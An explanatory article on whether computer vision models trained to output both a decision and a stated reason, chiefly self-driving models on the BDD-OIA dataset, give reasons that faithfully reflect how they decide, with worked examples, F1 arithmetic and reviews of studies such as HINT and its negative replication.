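# Do a Vision Model's Stated Reasons Reflect How It Decides? Faithfulness in Models Trained to Predict and Explain Together

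## What does it mean for a model's stated reason to be faithful?

Some computer vision models output a reason with each decision. In a car, such a model might take one image from the front camera and output the action "stop" and the explanation "the traffic light is red". It learned to do this from street images that people had labeled with both the right action and the reason for it. The design is meant to let people check a decision by reading the reason. That works only if the reason is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the decision, and training does not guarantee this.

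Suppose the light at the junction is red and the car should stop. The model's decision to stop and its statement that the light is red are then both correct, but the light may not be why the car stopped. There may also be a queue of cars ahead with their brake lights on, and the model may have learned to output "stop" whenever brake lights fill the lane, because queues and red lights appeared together in thousands of images. A different part of the model could have produced the words about the traffic light, and a passenger reading them on a display would have no way of knowing that.

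### Inside the network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by running labelled examples through it, measuring the error in its output and adjusting the numbers to reduce that error. The early steps turn an image's pixels into other lists of numbers, called internal features. One feature may rise when the image contains an edge, another when it contains a lit lamp. A head is the last few layers of the network, which turn the shared features into one kind of output.

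The network in the example has one head for actions and one for reasons. A network trained to output both is called a joint model, and training it on human-given reasons as well as correct decisions is called explanation supervision. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents an early joint model for driving, which outputs any of four actions and any of 21 reasons for each street image.

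Each head weights the features separately. The action head could rely on the feature for brake lights while the reason head relies on the feature for a red traffic light, and both heads would give the right answer in most training images. The stated reason explains the action only if the red-traffic-light feature also affects the action head's calculation, and affects it enough on the given image to produce "stop".

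This is a claim about causes, so testing it requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input, a concept or a stated reason to see whether the decision changes. For example, one could repaint the lamp green, leave the rest of the image alone and run the network again. If the output changes from "stop" to "move forward", the lamp mattered. If it stays at "stop", the lamp was not necessary, but it may still have contributed to the decision. Xu and colleagues illustrate their paper with a car that slows for a red light and for pedestrians on the crossing. A sensible driver would slow down for either one, so one would have to change the pedestrians as well, both alone and together with the lamp, before ruling the lamp out.

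The red light is a labelled concept because people marked it in the training images and the developers trained the network to detect it. The brake lights are an unlabelled concept, a feature that nobody named but that the network learned because it helped with the actions. Jing, Xia and colleagues draw this distinction for driving models in *InAction*, calling the concepts explicit and implicit. They also argue that no finite list of reasons can cover every scene on the road. If the list has no entry for whatever drove the decision, the reason head cannot output a faithful reason, however well its developers trained it. The nearest entry to a row of brake lights on the list of 21 is "obstacle: car", which would also fit a van parked across the lane.

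### Faithful and plausible

The standard definitions come from work on language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Researchers still use these definitions, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). A reason that matches what human annotators wrote also counts as plausible, since the annotators wrote down reasons that seemed good to them.

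Plausibility and faithfulness can occur separately. "The traffic light is red" is plausible but unfaithful if brake lights caused the stop. A reason can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose the car stops on an empty street and outputs "obstacle: person", when the only person in view is a life-size figure on a poster at a bus stop. A passenger would reject that reason. But if the network's feature for people responded to the poster and that response caused the stop, the reason accurately describes the decision and would help an engineer find the fault.

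A reason can also be true of the scene and still play no part in the decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022), a thesis on models that answer questions about images, quotes the researcher Camburu's definition, under which a faithful explanation describes how the model reached its answer, whatever the correct argument for that answer may be. If a pupil copies the result of a sum from a neighbour and then writes out flawless working, the working is a correct argument but doesn't describe how the pupil got the result.

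Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is much shorter than the process it describes and must leave something out, so the two will always differ on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. The car's stated reason, for example, could be faithful at empty junctions, where the lamp is the only sign that it should stop, and unfaithful in traffic.

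What counts as a faithful reason also depends on where the reason sits in the computation. In a model with two separate heads, the action head never reads the stated reason. If someone replaced "the traffic light is red" with "road is clear", the car would still stop. The reason can therefore be faithful only as an accurate report of the features the action head used. A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) is a newer kind of system that takes camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a path for the car. If the text comes before the path, it can influence the path, so it can be held to a stricter standard.

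Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, do so. If someone overwrites the stated manoeuvre "lane keeping" with "turn right", they require the path to turn right, with no other channel through which the images could restore the original plan. Write *o* for the images, *z* for the last step of the text and *a* for the path. The condition is then

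p(*a* | *z*, *o*) = p(*a* | *z*),

so that once the text is fixed, the images make no further difference to the path. They describe this as a strong assumption, and it probably asks too much if one takes it literally, because a path needs the exact shape of the road and the words "turn right" do not contain it. Current systems seem to be a long way from even a loose version: in the driving VLAs tested for *CausalDriveBench* (2026), the text arises in parallel with the path and has almost no influence on it.

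### Three questions about one reason

Much confusion about stated reasons comes from treating three questions as one: whether the reason matches the human label, whether it describes the image correctly, and whether it produced the decision. The answers can differ, as four versions of the street scene show.

| What happens | Matches the label? | True of the image? | Produced the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
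| The model outputs "the traffic light is red", the annotator chose the same reason, and the red lamp drives the stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The outputs and the label are the same, but brake lights drive the stop | Yes | Yes | No |
| The red lamp drives the stop, but the annotator marked only the pedestrians | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model outputs "obstacle: person", and a figure on a poster drives the stop | No | No | Yes |

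A stated reason may differ from the label and still be true of the image, more often than one might expect. Jing and colleagues point out that people explain the same scene differently, especially when it is complicated. They also criticize some labels as too coarse. "Obstacles on the right lane" counts as a reason not to turn right, although a driver's choice would depend on how far away the obstacles are. In one case, they noticed that the model of Xu and colleagues gave "traffic light is green" and "obstacle: car" as reasons for the action "forward". Both may well have been true of the street, but the second is a reason to stop, and the outputs don't show how the network got from the two reasons to driving on.

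A true description is just as poor a guide to what produced the decision. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in driving models, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may describe a scene correctly but still output a poor path. They add that the text can look like reasoning when a separate planner or action head produced the action.

The three questions also need different evidence. Researchers can check whether a reason matches the label by comparing two lists, and whether it is true by looking at the image. Neither check shows what produced the decision. Researchers have to test this indirectly, because nobody can observe the process directly in a form that people can read. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out two shortcuts. The first is asking people to rate the explanations, since anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful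 would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The second is comparing the explanations with human labels, because labels record what the model should have done, and a good explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too.

### The F1 score

Research on joint models commonly reports agreement with human labels as an F1 score. For example, suppose annotators chose "the traffic light is red" for 20 of 100 street images. If the model outputs that reason for 25 images, including 15 of the annotators' 20, there are 15 true positives, 10 false positives (the model output the reason but the annotators did not choose it) and 5 false negatives (the annotators chose it but the model did not output it).

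Precision is the share of the model's outputs that agree with the annotators, here 15/25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the annotators' labels that the model reproduced, here 15/20 = 0.75. The F1 score combines them in a mean that stays close to the lower value:

F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67.

A perfect F1 score is 1. Plain accuracy is higher here, at 85 per cent, because it also counts the 70 images out of 100 where the model and the annotators both left the reason out. A model that never gave the reason would still be 80 per cent accurate, but its F1 would be 0.

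When there are many possible labels, the score depends on how you average it. Averaged over all predictions, Xu and colleagues' best model scored 0.734 for actions and 0.422 for reasons. Averaging the per-label scores instead gave 0.718 for actions and only 0.208 for reasons. This second average gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, and some of the reasons are very rare. Annotators chose "traffic light is green" 7,805 times but "no lane on the left" only 150 times. The model probably learned the common reasons passably but many of the rare ones hardly at all.

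None of these figures measures faithfulness. If the model decided to stop because of brake lights, the stated reason "the traffic light is red" still counts as a true positive. The reason based on the poster at the bus stop counts as a false positive and lowers the score, even though it was faithful.

### Who relies on stated reasons

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) lists the people who may need a car's explanations, including passengers, other road users, developers, auditors, regulators, accident investigators and insurers. The harm a merely plausible reason can do depends on who reads it.

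Unfaithful reasons can hide a dangerous fault when two cues usually occur together. Suppose a driving model stops in response to brake lights but outputs "the traffic light is red." It will look sound in city traffic tests, where there are usually cars waiting at red lights. Late at night, when no cars are waiting, it may drive straight through a red light. A faithful reason would have mentioned the brake lights, so an engineer could have found the fault beforehand.

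Omeiza and colleagues describe the "Molly problem", a case posed by the International Telecommunication Union, in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone and there are no witnesses. The car's account of what it detected and which rules it acted on would be a clue to the cause, but a plausible but unfaithful account would lead investigators to the wrong component. Jacovi and Goldberg give a similar case from the courts, where a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

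For passengers, explanations matter because they affect trust. Omeiza and colleagues note that people who trust a system too much rely on it for things it can't do, while people who trust it too little don't use it. Explanations are supposed to help people trust the system as much as its abilities justify. But a reason that merely sounds right can increase trust without justifying it, a risk that *State over Tokens* (2025) describes for the reasoning text of language models.

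Explanations can still help the people in the car. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) describes CW-Net, a technique that explains a self-driving car's behaviour through concepts people understand. It helped drivers predict what the car would do in surprising situations. Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept better user performance as proof of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to believe the system, though the highlights have nothing to do with how it reached its answers. The CW-Net result is somewhat stronger evidence than that, because drivers predicted the car's behaviour in unusual scenes, where a reason unconnected with the decision should mislead them.

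Readers also differ in how much faithfulness they need. A passenger wondering why the car has stopped may be content with a true remark about the traffic light, but an investigator needs to know what caused the car to stop. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of explanations for self-driving cars, found that only 67 of the 135 papers it covered specified whom the explanations were for.

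## How is a model trained to decide and explain at once?

Researchers had trained vision models to write sentences supporting their answers before anyone built a joint model for driving. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a system to name the species of a bird in a photograph and then write, for instance, that it is a western grebe because it has a red eye. The system learned from 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with five human-written sentences per photograph. Those sentences described the birds but gave no reasons for identifying them, so Hendricks and colleagues also rewarded the system during training for sentences from which a second program could guess the species.

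In this design, the model predicts the species first, and the part that writes the sentence receives that prediction along with the image. The species can help prevent mistakes, such as calling a red eye a red eyebrow, by making "red eye" the likelier phrase. But the words can then come from what grebes usually look like, regardless of what the network detected in this photograph. Hendricks and colleagues did not claim that the sentences describe how the model decides. They distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model arrives at its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justification because it seemed more useful to non-experts.

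Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected actual reasons from annotators, who explained the answers to questions about images, such as "Is this a healthy meal?", and completed sentences saying how they could tell what a person was doing. The system picks an answer, then uses it to produce a written justification and a heat map of the evidence. When it wrongly classified an activity as vacuuming, it highlighted an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner and wrote a justification to match. The explanations still helped people guess whether the system had identified an activity correctly. They were right 80.5 per cent of the time with explanations and 51.5 per cent without.

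The part of the model that picks the answer has its own heat map, and Park and colleagues compared both maps with the regions that people had marked as evidence. On the activity images, the explanation's map had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the human marks, while the answer's map had a correlation of 0.01, or practically none. The answer apparently relied on different regions from the explanation. An earlier version of the work, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), also concludes that the model may attend to different evidence when it decides and when it justifies its decision.

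### Tying the words to the controller

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues tried to close this gap. Their controller takes dashboard-camera video and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. It has an attention map, a set of weights that determine how much each image region contributes to the rest of the calculation. A second network writes a sentence such as "the car slows down because the light is red". Kim and colleagues call an explanation introspective if it draws on the controller's internal state, and a rationalization if it only justifies the behaviour afterwards.

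The model has three versions. Under strong alignment, the writing network receives the image through the controller's attention map. Under weak alignment, it has a separate map, and training penalizes differences between that map and the controller's. The rationalizing version has a separate map and no penalty. In all three, the writing network also receives the controller's commands.

On a measure of word overlap with human explanations, the best weakly aligned version scored 69.5 and the rationalizing version 62.0, but part of that gap comes from a different controller setting. With the same setting, weak alignment scored 64.2 and strong alignment 62.2. Human judges accepted 66.0 per cent of the weakly aligned explanations, 64.0 per cent of the rationalizations and 62.4 per cent of the explanations from the strongly aligned version, which has the tightest link to the controller. The judges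 rated only 250 clips, so each version differs from the next by four or five clips.

Both measures reward plausibility anyway. The human explanations came from annotators who watched the videos and imagined themselves as driving instructors, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these are rationalizations too. They also concede that a region with high attention may have no effect on the controller. Even if it does, the controller and the explanation may depend on different things within that region, since a red lamp and the brake lights below it can easily fall in the same patch of the image.

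### The BDD-OIA dataset

Xu and colleagues replaced free sentences with a fixed list of 21 reasons. Explaining becomes a classification task in which the network labels each reason yes or no, and this takes much less training data than learning to write sentences. They argued that few objects in a street should change what a driver does, and that each of these has its own reason. The list could later include unusual cases, such as a broken tree limb in the road.

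They took their images from BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving videos. Most driving is straight ahead, so they kept only busy scenes, with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. This left 22,924 five-second clips, which they called BDD-OIA (for "object induced actions"). Paid online workers marked the possible actions in each clip and the reasons for them. The dataset is still in use. *Beyond Fixed Thresholds and Domain-Specific Benchmarks for Explainable Multi-Task Classification* (2026) compares it with two newer test sets that have the same actions and reasons.

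| Action | Reasons, with the number of times annotators chose them |
|---|---|
| Move forward | Traffic light is green 7,805; road is clear 4,838; follow traffic 3,489 |
| Stop or slow down | Traffic light 5,381; obstacle: rider 5,255; traffic sign 1,539; obstacle: others 455; obstacle: car 233; obstacle: person 163 |
| Turn or change lane to the left | Traffic light allows 885; obstacles on the left lane 666; front car turning left 365; solid line on the left 316; on the left-turn lane 154; no lane on the left 150 |
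| Turn or change lane to the right | On the right-turn lane 6,081; obstacles on the right lane 4,514; no lane on the right 4,503; traffic light allows 4,022; solid line on the right 3,660; front car turning right 2,161 |

Some of these counts look odd. Riders outnumber cars as obstacles by more than twenty to one, although the scenes contain an average of 11.8 vehicles. Annotators judged a left turn possible about as often as a right turn (5,064 and 5,470 times), yet they chose "on the right-turn lane" forty times as often as "on the left-turn lane". The numbers are probably right, because *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) lists the same ones and the counts in Voxel51's *BDDOIA Safe/Unsafe Action Dataset for FiftyOne* differ by only a few. But neither source shows that each number is paired with the right reason, and the names of the reasons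 may have been mismatched with the data at some point. Findings about individual reasons in this dataset are therefore less reliable than the overall averages.

The action labels record every action the car could take, so a "decision" in this dataset is closer to a list of permitted moves than to a choice between them. Xu and colleagues also tried labels from the car's motion sensors, which show what the driver did. Only 111 of the 11,236 training images were then labeled as left turns, and the F1 score for left turns was 0.133, compared with 0.522 when the network learned from all the possible actions.

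According to Xu and colleagues, the reasons listed under turns explain why the action is *not* possible. For example, if a network outputs "solid line on the left" together with "move forward", the line explains why "turn left" is missing. This reason could be tested by removing the line from the image and checking whether the network then outputs "turn left". Other labels in the same group, such as "traffic light allows", read more like reasons to turn.

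The same reason can also accompany different actions. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, show two images for which the annotators gave "obstacle: car" as the only reason. The annotators allowed only "stop" for one image, but "stop", "left" and "right" for the other. Sawada and Nakamura say it is hard to tell from the image whether the car could turn, and suggest that video might help. The annotators had labelled whole clips, but Xu and colleagues gave their network only the last frame of each, so some reasons may depend on movement that is missing from the network's input.

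### From one image to two outputs

The network begins with Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector. Xu and colleagues first trained it on BDD100K, then froze it so that later training could not change it. The detector turns the image into a grid of features, with 2,048 numbers at each position, and proposes boxes that may contain objects.

A global module compresses the grid to 256 numbers at each of 7 × 7 positions, which gives a coarse summary of the whole scene. The network also cuts out the grid features inside each proposed box and attaches a copy of this summary to them. The box features need this context because the same van calls for different actions when it is parked at the kerb and when it blocks the lane.

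A selector then scores each box and keeps the ten with the highest scores. Nobody labelled which objects matter, so the selector has to learn this from the errors in the final outputs. The network condenses the ten boxes into one list of numbers, and three final layers turn that list into four action outputs and 21 reason outputs. Each output can be read as a probability.

The model predicts both reasons and actions from the image, and no reason output feeds into an action output. Sawada and Nakamura write this design as *x* → (*c*, *y*), where *x* is the image, *c* the reasons and *y* the actions. They contrast it with *x* → *c* → *y*, where the actions depend on the image only through the reasons.

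### The loss function

Training needs one number for the total error, called the loss. Xu and colleagues use

L = L_A + λL_E.

Here L_A is the sum of the errors on the four actions and L_E (E for "explanation") is the sum of the errors on the 21 reasons. Each error is a binary cross-entropy. If the network gives a label probability *p*, the error is −ln *p* when the annotators chose that label and −ln(1 − *p*) when they did not. For example, if the annotators chose the red traffic light as a reason, an output of 0.9 for it gives an error of about 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

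The weight λ (lambda) sets how much errors on the reasons add to the training loss. At λ = 0, they add nothing. At λ = 1, an error on a reason adds as much as an equal error on an action. Since there are 21 reasons and four actions, the reasons may well make up most of the loss in that case.

Each term in the loss compares one output with its own label, and no term compares the actions with the reasons. In the example of the car at the red light, brake lights could drive the output "stop" while the traffic light drives the output "the traffic light is red". If both outputs have probability 0.9, the loss is the same as if the traffic light had driven both to 0.9. Training therefore does not directly favour the faithful network over the unfaithful one.

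The two tasks affect each other through the layers they share. An adjustment that reduces errors on the reasons also changes the global module and the selector, and the actions depend on both. Training on human reasons can therefore change how the network decides, even if the reason it states did not produce the decision.

F1 scores usually treat the two outputs separately as well. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (2026) introduces a joint F1 score that counts only correct action-reason pairs. It treats 33 of the 84 possible pairs as valid. The score penalizes a right action with a wrong reason, but it still measures only agreement with the labels.

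### What the reasons do for the actions

Xu and colleagues trained the network with several values of λ to find out whether the reasons helped. The table gives the F1 scores for each action, all actions together, and all reasons together.

| F1 score | λ = 0 (actions only) | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = ∞ (reasons only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.784 | 0.829 | – |
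| Stop | 0.758 | 0.760 | 0.769 | 0.781 | – |
| Left | 0.419 | 0.504 | 0.562 | 0.630 | – |
| Right | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.634 | – |
| All actions | 0.675 | 0.696 | 0.709 | 0.734 | – |
| All reasons | – | 0.329 | 0.371 | 0.422 | 0.418 |

The action score rises from 0.675 without reasons to 0.734 at λ = 1. Left turns gain by far the most (0.211) and stopping gains the least (0.023).

Xu and colleagues think the network improves because the reasons expose it to the causes of actions. The label "stop" alone doesn't identify which of the many things in a busy street calls for stopping, but adding "the traffic light is red" does. They also suggest that the reasons keep the network from overfitting to accidental details of its training images, and that this helps most with turns because turns are rarer. Extra labels can raise accuracy in other ways, so the gain alone does not show that the network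 learned to decide for the stated reasons.

The gain may also depend on the task. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a model that predicts what a driver is about to do. Its action accuracy was 72.1 per cent without explanations, 71.1 at λ = 0.01, 74.3 at λ = 0.1 and 73.2 at λ = 0.5. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, explanation accuracy rose from 5.7 to 28.3 per cent while action accuracy fell slightly, so a model's explanations can evidently improve a lot without its decisions improving.

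### What the actions do for the reasons

Xu and colleagues trained one network only on reasons (λ = ∞). Its reasons scored 0.418 against the human labels, almost the same as the joint network's 0.422, even though it had never learned to choose an action and so had no decision to explain. A reason score at this level therefore can't be evidence that the reasons describe a decision.

The choice of objects made little difference to the reasons either. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues had the network take ten boxes at random instead of the ten with the highest scores. The reasons scored 0.413 with random boxes, 0.422 with selected ones, and 0.419 with the global summary and no boxes at all. The choice affected actions more. Using selected boxes instead of random ones raised the overall action score from 0.709 to 0.734, and the score for left turns from 0.499 to 0.630. Xu and colleagues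 infer that explanations benefit mostly from the context of the scene. This fits poorly with the purpose of the reasons, which is to name the particular objects that call for an action.

These results suggest that the network's reasons and actions depend partly on different evidence. The reasons seem to come mostly from the general look of the street, while the actions, especially turns, seem to depend more on particular objects. If so, the joint network could easily give an accurate reason that played little part in its decision.

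The figures can't prove this, though, because they compare networks that were trained separately. Two networks can reach the same average score while using different features and making mistakes on different images. Joint training might have tied the reasons closely to the actions without changing the reason score. The random boxes are also a weak test, because each one still includes the global summary, and ten boxes from a crowded street may contain the object that matters. Xu and colleagues report one score for each setting, so differences of 0.004 and 0.009 could be chance. They also report no intervention on a single trained network, which would be a more direct test.

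## Why does training on reasons not make them the model's own?

A joint model's loss scores actions and reasons separately, so it does not require both to be based on the same evidence. A small example shows how much the evidence used by the two heads can differ even when neither makes any training errors.

### A toy example

Suppose the training set has 100 street scenes. In 60 of them, the traffic light is red, the car ahead has its brake lights on, and the annotators chose "stop" and "the traffic light is red". In the other 40, the light is green, no brake lights are on, and the annotators chose "move forward" and "the traffic light is green".

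Let *r* be 1 when the light is red and 0 when it is green. Let *b* be 1 when there are brake lights ahead and 0 when there are none. Now suppose that training produces a network that computes

stop = *b*

"the traffic light is red" = *r*

and outputs "move forward" whenever it does not output "stop". The labels call for *r* in both lines, but *b* equals *r* in all 100 scenes. Both heads are therefore always right, and both parts of the loss are zero. (Real outputs are probabilities, so real losses only come close to zero.) A network that computes stop = *r* also has zero loss. Training changes a network only to reduce its error, so it would leave either one as it is. Giving the reasons more weight makes no difference, because λ × 0 is still 0.

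On an empty road with a red light (*r* = 1, *b* = 0), the first network outputs "the traffic light is red" and drives on.

Two cues rarely coincide perfectly, so suppose that 4 of the 60 red lights have no car waiting at them. The network drives on in those four scenes but acts correctly in the other 96, so its score is 96 per cent on actions, while its score on reasons is 100 per cent. Its F1 score for "stop" is 0.97, far above the 0.781 that Xu and colleagues' best model reached on real streets, so nobody would suspect a fault from the scores.

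The four scenes do add to the loss. If the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.01 in each of them, each adds −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, and only a network that uses the lamp can eliminate that error. With enough training, the action head would probably come to use it. But developers often stop training before a network fits every exception, because some exceptions are labelling mistakes, and four scenes with a red light but no brake lights look much like mislabelled ones.

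Real systems sometimes fail in a similar way. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) includes tests of LMDrive, a driving model that follows instructions in ordinary language. In these tests, only the tested car faced a constant red light. The car ignored the light and drove across the junction when it started from a standstill. When it approached at 4 metres per second, it ignored the light and also turned right instead of going straight on. Missing brake lights are only one possible cause of these failures.

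### Four ways to connect a reason to a decision

Whether a network can behave like the one in the example depends on how its developers connect the two outputs. In the table, *x* is the image, *c* the stated reason and *y* the decision.

| Wiring | Calculation | Can the stated reason affect the decision? | Empty road, red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads side by side | *x* → *c* and *x* → *y* | No | May output "the traffic light is red" and drive on |
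| Decision computed only from reasons | *x* → *c* → *y* | Yes, and the image has no other route to the decision | Stops if it outputs "the traffic light is red" |
| Reason first, image still available | *x* → *c*, then *x* and *c* → *y* | Yes, but it need not | May output "the traffic light is red" and drive on |
| Decision first, reason afterwards | *x* → *y*, then *x* and *y* → *c* | No | May drive on and output "the traffic light is green" |

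Xu and colleagues' network has two heads side by side. Sawada and Nakamura warn that in such models the concepts may not affect the task at all.

Computing the decision only from the reasons rules out the failure in the toy example, because the action layers receive *r* but not *b*. *e-SNLI* (2018) tests a version of this design on text. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One network writes an explanation, and a second network infers the answer from it. In a manual check of 100 explanations from the better version, about 64 per cent were correct, well above the share for a model that answered first. According to Ambsdorf, the design lowered accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point in that test, but on a later dataset with more possible answers it did considerably worse than answering first.

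Even this design does not guarantee faithfulness. *NILE* (2020) points out that people phrase explanations of a contradiction differently from explanations of an agreement. The first network might therefore determine the answer and then write an explanation in the matching form, leaving the second network to infer the answer from that form. The decision would then still come before the explanation. A list of yes-or-no reasons has no phrasing, but its numerical values can carry extra information in a similar way, a problem called leakage.

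If the model writes its reason first but can still use the image, its decision can depend on the reason, the image, or both. It could write "the traffic light is red" and still compute stop = *b*. Foutter and colleagues' condition for driving VLAs would exclude such a model, because it requires that the images make no further difference to the decision once the text is fixed.

When the decision comes first, the influence can only run the other way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* writes this order as

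*ŷ* ~ p(*ŷ* | *x*), then *z* ~ p(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*),

where *ŷ* is the predicted answer and *z* the explanation. On the empty road, the part that produces the reason receives "move forward" along with the image. It may output "the traffic light is green", since that reason accompanied "move forward" in every training scene. This reason fits the action better than "the traffic light is red" would, but it is false, and a passenger who saw only the display would find nothing odd about it.

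### Does a gain in accuracy show that the model uses the reasons?

Xu and colleagues found that their model chose better actions when it also learned reasons, and they took this as a sign that it had learned what causes the actions. One can test this inference by training a second copy of the model on wrong reasons. If these help just as much, the gain can't have come from the content of the reasons.

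Researchers ran this check on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. Such models can often guess the answer from the question alone. A model asked about the colour of some bananas may answer "yellow" even when they are green. The VQA-CP dataset penalises this guessing by making the common answers in the test different from those in training. For example, the usual answer to a question beginning "What sport" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test.

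Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to make a model rely on the parts of an image that people use. They had maps of these parts for about 6 per cent of the data, from an earlier experiment in which people sharpened regions of a blurred image until they could answer a question about it. For each region, they calculated how much small changes in its features affect the score of the right answer. HINT keeps the ordinary loss on the answers and adds a penalty whenever ranking two regions by this effect gives a different order from people's. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.49 to 46.73 per cent. They concluded that the model was "right for the right reasons".

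Selvaraju and colleagues also tried supervising the model's attention map directly, and accuracy stayed at 39.37%. The layers after the attention map can still compute the answer from the question alone. To test which image regions mattered, they masked regions and measured how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with attention, compared with 0.48 for the measure that HINT uses. So developers can train an attention map to resemble human attention without changing what the answer depends on, and the same may be true of a stated reason.

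Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, then repeated the HINT training with the wrong regions. In one version they inverted the human scores, so that the model learned to rely on whatever people had ignored. In two others they used random scores, which stayed fixed in one and were redrawn on every pass through the data in the other. The table gives average percentage accuracy over five runs.

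| Regions used in training | VQA-CP, test | VQA-CP, training | Standard dataset, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 71.9 | 59.4 |

The irrelevant and random regions helped as much as the relevant ones, and the differences between the versions on the VQA-CP test were not statistically significant. A second method, which uses human explanations to choose the regions, showed the same pattern, and every version scored between 49.1 and 49.2.

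Shrestha and colleagues explain the gains as regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set and less common in the test set. Any disturbance that weakens the model's tendency to answer "no" therefore raises the test score. Weakening it would also explain why accuracy fell on the training set and on the standard dataset. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 41.1 to 65.2 per cent with relevant regions and to 66.9 per cent with fixed random ones. On number questions, which require the model to find and count objects, it rose only from 12.0 to 13.8 per cent with either.

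They then dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushes the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying the penalty to just 1 per cent of the training data gave 48.9 per cent, slightly more than HINT.

HINT did have some effect on what the model relied on. When the model was trained with relevant regions, its most influential region was among the three people found most relevant in 29.76 per cent of its correct answers, a higher share than in the versions trained with wrong regions. But the accuracy gain evidently did not depend on this improvement.

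### Replies and newer evidence

The negative result does not cover every way of using human explanations. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined a penalty like HINT's with others, including one that trains the model to answer from only the regions that people marked. On computer-generated images, with the usual answers changed between training and test, accuracy rose from 36.80 to 43.78 per cent. With random regions it fell to 33.28, so the choice of regions mattered here. HINT reached 37.96 in the same test, less than the 39.08 achieved by hiding random parts of the image during training.

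Ying and colleagues also compared individual answers. Answers with faithful and highly plausible explanations were right about 90 per cent of the time, while those with faithful but very implausible explanations were right only about 12.5 per cent of the time. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy. These are correlations, as they acknowledge, but they suggest that a plausible explanation is a sign of a correct answer only if the explanation is already known to be faithful.

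Another objection concerns the quality of the training data. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found that the object detector often missed or misidentified the things a question was about. In one large dataset, only 30 per cent of the training questions had all the visual information needed to answer them. After Reich and Schultz supplied the missing objects and corrected the marks, supervising attention raised accuracy from 62.54 to 66.17 per cent, and HINT raised it to 64.17 per cent, on test questions that had complete information and changed answer patterns. Attention supervision may therefore have more potential than Selvaraju and colleagues' result suggested. But the improvements were inconsistent on a second dataset, which uses the same kind of human attention maps as HINT, so Shrestha and colleagues' main finding largely stands.

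The newest evidence comes from a setup close to the toy example. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a misleading cue: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. At the strongest setting, the cue matched the type of clothing in 95 per cent of training images. They then tested the models on images with random cues. The human explanation was the outline of the garment.

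Penalties on the model's heat maps moved up to 14 percentage points of the highlighted importance onto the garment, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on copies of the images showing only the garment raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This worked best for the square and the background, which the outline cuts away, and less well for the tint, which also covers the garment. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. Agreement with human explanations improved because the training rewarded it, but the decisions changed much less.

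A gain in a joint driving model is probably even weaker evidence. HINT and the heat-map penalties act on the calculation that produces the answer, but the loss on a separate reason head can change the action only through layers used for both the reason and the action.

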